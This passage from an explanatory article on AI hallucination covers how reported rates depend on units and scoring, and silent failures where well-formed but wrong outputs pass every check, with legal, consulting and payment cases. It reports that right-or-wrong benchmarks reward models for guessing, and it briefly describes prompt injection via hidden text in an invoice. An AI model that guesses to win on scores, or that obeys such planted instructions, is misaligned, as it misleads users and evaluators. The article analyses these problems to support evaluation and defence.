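With *p* at 2%, the chance of at least one error is 18% for an answer with 10 claims and 33% for one with 20. The researchers suggest length as one reason for Westlaw's higher rate, though it probably isn't the only one. If Lexis+ AI kept its error rate per word but wrote 350-word answers, its rate would rise from 17% to about 26% by the same formula, still below Westlaw's 33%. This is a rough estimate because errors in one answer are often related.

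Evaluators can avoid the effect of response length by counting errors per claim instead of per response. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report that accompanied the model in August 2025, reports both measures. For the standard version of GPT-5, the share of factual claims with an error was 26% lower than for GPT-4o, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 44% lower. The second figure makes the same improvement sound much more impressive, and it excludes minor errors, which the first includes.

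*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) uses another unit, the individual mention of a law or precedent. When OpenAI's o3 answered without examples in the prompt, 236 of its 681 mentions (34.7%) were hallucinations. This figure isn't comparable to Westlaw's 33%, which is a share of whole responses. The Japanese study also counts only names and numbers that don't match a real law or precedent, and quotations that contradict their source. A real precedent that doesn't support the argument would count as a hallucination in Magesh and colleagues' study but not in this one.

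The overall rate also depends on the mix of mentions. The study reports a hallucination rate of 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for laws, so a model could lower its overall rate by citing fewer precedents without becoming more reliable about either.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that how benchmarks score abstentions affects the models as well as their reported hallucination rates. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing right, its expected score is *p* for a guess and 0 for "I don't know". Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even when the question asks for a stranger's birthday. Developers who want high scores have a reason to train models that always guess.

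In the invoice example, suppose the model guesses the ten totals it had declined to give and gets two of them right. If the two unsupported answers count as correct, its accuracy rises from 75% to 77%, but its wrong answers also rise from 15 to 23. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would rank the guessing model higher.

OpenAI's 2025 post about the paper gives a real example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions:

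| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, wins by two points on accuracy even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. With a penalty of *c* points, the expected score for a guess is

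*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). To make a model answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the benchmark should therefore set *c* to *t* / (1 − *t*). For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3, and for 90% it is 9. With a penalty of 1, the careful model in the invoice example scores 75 − 15 = 60, while the guessing one scores 77 − 23 = 54. AA-Omniscience's main index works this way, with one point off for a wrong answer and none for an abstention.

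"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because developers would still compete on ordinary benchmarks that reward guessing. It proposes changing how those benchmarks are scored. This seems right about the incentives, but nobody can set the penalty for a wrong answer without knowing how much harm it does. A model that declines every question scores zero, which beats any model with a negative score but is useless to a customer. The problem already arises in practice, since 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete.

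A penalty also has no effect if the output format doesn't let the model abstain. Usman's experiment used required fields, so a score with a penalty would have reflected the schema as much as the model.

### What a report should state

A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report that gives it also states:

- **The reference:** The report should name what the evaluators compared the outputs with and how complete it was. If a legal database lacks a valid case, an automatic check can mistake a correct citation for an invention, as Churilov's check did with valid Python imports. The full title of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* goes as far as to say that coverage "determines" the reported rates.
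- **The unit:** A rate per claim, per citation or per response can differ several-fold for the same text. For rates per response, the average length also matters.
- **Abstentions and hedged answers:** The report should give their numbers and say whether the total includes them. Magesh and colleagues counted most refusals as incomplete, but for the 22 questions with a false premise, they accepted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.
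- **Malformed outputs:** The evaluators should score their content where a person can still read it. The employee in the invoice example could have read a total despite a missing brace, which would have narrowed the range of 13 to 18 wrong answers.
- **Separate scores for format and content:** The invoice company should report that well-typed outputs rose from 95 to 100 and known wrong answers from 13 to 15. A single combined score could hide the second change behind the first.

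The simplest way to meet most of these requirements is to publish the counts, like those in the first invoice table, so that readers can calculate the rate under whichever definition they prefer. Magesh and colleagues also released a random half of their questions, with the tools' answers and their own labels, and kept the other half for future tests. Readers who find the study's definition too broad can recount the released answers under a narrower one, which they can't do with Thomson Reuters' figure of 90%.

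## Why do well-typed wrong answers matter for safety?

When the company in the invoice example switched on constrained decoding, the accounting program accepted five outputs it would previously have rejected, and two of them were wrong. A program that receives a malformed output stops and reports an error, so the failure has a known time and place, but it stores, displays or acts on a well-typed wrong output without reporting an error.

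A well-typed wrong answer is a silent failure. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent failure modes" in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* for early mistakes that spread through a model's later steps without triggering a correction. They were describing a model's own reasoning, but the same thing can happen when a model passes its output to other software.

### A payment that passes every check

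Suppose the company now lets the model pay bills by calling a function. The invoice for 412.50 euros comes from supplier 2017, but the model swaps two digits in the supplier number and two in the amount:

```json
{ "supplier": 2071, "amount": 421.50, "currency": "EUR" }
```

The call then goes through these checks:

| Check | Why the call passes |
|---|---|
| JSON parser | The braces, quotation marks and commas are in the right places |
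| Schema | The supplier is a whole number, the amount is a number and the currency is on the list |
| Supplier database | Supplier 2071 exists |
| Spending limit | The model may pay up to 1,000 euros without approval |
| Account balance | The company has enough money |
| Bank | The account belongs to the named supplier, because the software took both the name and the account number from that supplier's record |

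The bank confirms the payment, the accounting program marks the invoice as paid, and the model reports to an employee that it has paid the bill. Every check worked as designed, but none of them compared the payment with the invoice. The mistake may go unnoticed until supplier 2017 sends a reminder a month later.

By then, an employee who checks the monthly report against the company's accounts will find that they agree, because both contain the wrong payment.

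A malformed amount would have stopped the call before any money moved. The company might have paid late, but it would have known about the problem.

An employee who only asked the model for the total could also have noticed the mistake before paying. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that failures by AI agents, which act on their own, can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene.

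### An agent that gave away its tokens

An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde had been buying small amounts of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that starts as a joke, and giving them to people who asked. In February 2026, it sent a social media user its entire holding, which OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values at $441,000.

The trouble began with a format error. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash recounts that the agent had been inactive for over six hours when he found an error message about a tool name of more than 200 characters. He started a new session, which erased the earlier conversation. According to SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, the agent then had no memory of already owning a large number of tokens. It bought a few more to give away and checked its balance, which was 52 million. It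 treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent all of it.

The overlong name produced a message that identified the problem, and no money moved. The transfer, however, was valid, and a balance check would not have stopped it because the agent sent exactly the tokens it had. Comparing the gift with the purchase record would have exposed the mistake, and a limit on gift size would have reduced the loss. The payment could not be reversed because such transactions are final.

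The incident also complicates the case for visible failures. The format error did no damage, but the restart that cleared it erased the information the agent needed. Stopping a program is safe only if restarting it is also safe. This explanation comes from Pash's account, but the OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the incident to a misread donation request.

### Real cases, invented quotations

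Court records give a more detailed picture of well-formed errors. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief that contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The opinion by Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists all 21, so it is possible to work out which check would have caught each one:

| Error in the brief | Number | Check that would have caught it |
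|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation from a real court decision | 15 | Searching the decision for the quotation |
| Invented quotation from an opponent's brief | 1 | Searching that brief |
| Real decision cited for a point it doesn't support | 3 | Reading the decision |
| Decision that upheld a sanction, described as reversing one | 1 | Reading the decision |
| False claim that an opponent never served a formal motion | 1 | Checking the case file |

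Checking whether the cited decisions exist would have caught none of these errors. Elrod writes that false quotations and false statements of law now often come with the names of real cases, and that fake cases are easier to recognise. A schema would not catch the errors either. If it had a field for the outcome of an appeal that allowed "upheld" and "reversed", the wrong value would pass.

The court concluded that the lawyer had used AI to write most or all of the brief and had taken no steps to verify it. It would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more open about what happened, so the sum does not reflect the errors alone. The court had earlier considered a special rule for AI-generated filings but dropped it because lawyers already had a duty to submit accurate information. Her responsibility therefore did not depend on which errors count as hallucinations.

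In March 2026, another federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026). The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports that the lawyers cited fake cases, used quotations that weren't in the cited cases, and cited cases that didn't support their argument. Looking up the case names would have exposed only the fake cases.

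#### The Deloitte report

Similar errors cost the consulting company Deloitte part of its fee in Australia. The government had paid AU$440,000 for a report on an IT system that automated welfare penalties. Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025) describes references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The Australian news site Region notes that the judgment itself, *Amato v the Commonwealth*, is real.

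Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, discovered the problem when he read that a law professor had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. A library search would have shown that the book didn't exist, but finding the false quotation required checking the text of the judgment.

*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the corrected version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte wrote that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but checking the references can't establish it; someone would have to compare the findings with the remaining evidence.

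### Do official definitions mention format?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI risks. The generative AI profile in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the term "confabulation" for what is colloquially called "hallucination", and defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The profile also includes outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, and outputs that contradict the model's earlier statements.

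Neither passage mentions format. The payment of 421.50 euros is false content and diverges from the invoice, so its valid JSON makes no difference. Malformed output is a less clear case, because a literal reader could say that the wrong format diverges from the prompt. But NIST's examples suggest that it meant false content, such as a wrong summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis.

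The definition is also a weaker fit for automated payments because NIST describes the risk as users believing false content and acting on it. In the payment example, the software acts on the output directly, so no user has to believe it.

Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system "functions as intended by the developer or user". They don't mention format either. Under this definition, the wrong payment and a malformed call that stops the program are both reliability failures, whether or not they are hallucinations.

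A table in the same report lists hallucination separately from failures in basic reasoning and tool use. Its examples of hallucination include nonexistent legal precedents and a nonexistent fare policy for bereaved passengers, as in the Air Canada case. Its examples of tool-use failure include a failure of short-term working memory, which describes Lobstar Wilde's mistake quite well. But "these 52 million tokens are my new purchase" is also a false claim about the wallet, so it would be a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, though the tokens are gone under either classification.

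The category matters more for prevention, because a company that monitors only "hallucinations" might miss wrong tool calls. Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to decide who is liable for harm by AI agents, especially when several agents interact. Liability was easier to decide in the lawyer's case because she had signed the brief.

### What types contribute

Types can't tell a right payment from a wrong one, but they do help to make payments safer.

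Type checks stop a call with a missing amount or an unknown currency before it reaches the bank. The company can count these errors and investigate if they suddenly increase, but wrong amounts can still pass the checks when the count is zero.

They also limit what the model can do. If the payment function accepts only supplier numbers from the company's database, the model can't send money to a stranger. This also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or website to make an agent act against its user's wishes. An invoice might contain hidden text with the attacker's account number, but the function has no field for an account number. The attacker could still try to make the model pay the wrong supplier or too much. A maximum amount would limit the damage, and unlike an instruction in a prompt, it holds whatever the model writes.

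Finally, a schema can offer an option such as "needs_review", which sends the invoice to an employee. In Usman's experiment, some models used such an option and others mostly ignored it, so a company has to test whether its own model uses it.

Types also make the content easier to check. A program can read the total from a field called "total" and compare it with the invoice, whereas in free text it would first have to identify which number is the total.

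### Checks on content and what they miss

Each of the main checks on content would catch some errors in the payment but miss others:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the source | An amount or supplier name that isn't on the invoice | A number that is on the invoice but isn't the total, or an error in the invoice itself |
| Recomputation | A total that differs from the sum of the items | Errors that leave the sums consistent, and a wrong supplier |
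| Lookup | A supplier that doesn't exist | A real supplier that is the wrong one |
| Independent review | Potentially any of these errors | Mistakes that the reviewer shares or overlooks |

**Comparison with the source** is the most direct check. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, give an example in which the right total is €1,234.56 and the model returns €1,243.56. Their method scores a value from 0 to 1 by adding up four weighted tests:

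| Test | Weight | Right total | Swapped digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value appears in the document | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| It appears next to a label such as "Total Due" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| It has a valid format | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| It is within a plausible range | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.30** |

The wrong total gets its 0.30 from its format and size, which a schema could have checked. Without the document, both totals would get the same score.

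But suppose the invoice for 412.50 euros also mentions that last month's total was 421.50. The wrong amount then appears in the document and scores at least 0.60. If the software mistakes "last month's total" for the right label, the score is 1.00. The method also allows approximate matches in case the formatting differs, so it may match two numbers that differ only by swapped digits. An amount misread from a scan can pass this check, just as it can pass a strict type check.

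Recomputation doesn't require a copy of the right answer, but it only works when the values have a known relationship. It could have stopped Lobstar Wilde, because the tokens it owned before the purchase plus the tokens it bought should equal its new balance. Recomputation can't show whether a quotation is genuine.

Lookup is quick and takes little computation, but it depends on a complete list that nobody can tamper with, and a public package registry doesn't meet that standard. Lookup would also have missed all 21 errors in the Fletcher brief.

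**Independent review** is the most flexible check, but the reviewer has to be independent in practice. Cai and colleagues point out that several AI agents can share an error, and that asking a model repeatedly reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a smudge makes a 1 look like a 7, a model may return the same wrong total five times, and the agreement will look reassuring. A different model may also misread the digit.

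NIST warns of automation bias, which is excessive deference to automated systems and may grow as those systems become more reliable. An employee who has approved 500 correct payments will probably check the next one less carefully. Expertise also matters. Rudge recognised that the book was invented because he knew the professor's field.

These checks work best together. Recomputation would have caught only the wrong amount, while comparing the payment with the invoice would also have caught the wrong supplier. A reviewer could then concentrate on invoices that the software can't match.

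### "Zero Hallucination, by Construction"

Răduță and colleagues, who work for the software company FlowX.AI, turn this combination into a proposal called HALO. They concede that any language model can produce unsupported text, and argue that "zero hallucination" should describe the surrounding system instead. HALO has six layers. The model answers from approved documents, and the software limits the steps it can take. The others verify the output, withhold it if the evidence is too weak, record every step and monitor quality over time.

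This is a sensible way to design such a system. It is also far more candid than the claim that a model "cannot hallucinate", and it suggests useful questions for customers to ask a vendor, such as what the system does when it is unsure. But the title uses "zero hallucination" in a new sense, to mean that no hallucination reaches the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected". Even that claim is too strong, because the paper acknowledges in its limitations that some errors will still get through.

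The paper's main case study is explicitly fictional. In it, an insurer reduces its hallucination rate from 0.28 to 0.08 and raises its correctness from 0.72 to 0.88, still below its target of 0.90.

#### What the tests found

The real tests cover two of the six layers, by the paper's own count. They use RAGTruth, a public collection of responses by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, in which people marked the passages that the source contradicts or doesn't support. A simplified version of the matching method had to identify the responses with at least one such passage. Converting the reported rates into approximate numbers gives:

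| | All responses | Texts written from structured records |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,700 | 900 |
| With a hallucination | 943 | 579 |
| Correctly flagged | 794 | 551 |
| Flagged although sound | 1,119 | 292 |

Răduță and colleagues call the method a strong detector for structured records because of its F1 score of 0.776. F1 combines the share of hallucinations a method finds with the share of its warnings that are right. But the method flagged about 843 of the 900 responses, including roughly nine in ten of those without a hallucination. Flagging all 900 would have scored about 0.783, because most of them contained a hallucination.

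The method does somewhat better on a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Given a random hallucinated response and a random sound one, it rates the hallucinated one as more suspicious 67% of the time for structured records and 64% overall. Guessing would give 50%, so the signal is real but weak. RAGTruth tests whole texts, so the method may do better on a single field such as an invoice total.

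The paper also simulates withholding the lowest-scoring half of the responses. This raises the share of sound responses from 65.1% to 76.0%, but about 324 of the 1,350 responses that reach the user would still contain a hallucination, roughly a third of the original 943.

Language models used as judges did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini each ranked the hallucinated response as more suspicious about 84% to 85% of the time. This is awkward for the paper's argument that matching remedies the blind spots a judge shares with the model it checks. Averaging the matching and judge scores gave slightly worse rankings than the judge alone, though it slightly improved average precision. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that a better way of combining the scores would help.

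HALO's central claim is that the share of errors that escape is the product of the shares each layer misses. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% get past when they miss the same errors. The test results don't include how often matching catches an error that the judge misses, so they provide no estimate of the share that gets past both.

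Constrained decoding ensures a valid format "by construction." HALO's content checks only estimate whether an answer is right, so any threshold lets some wrong answers through or holds back some right ones.
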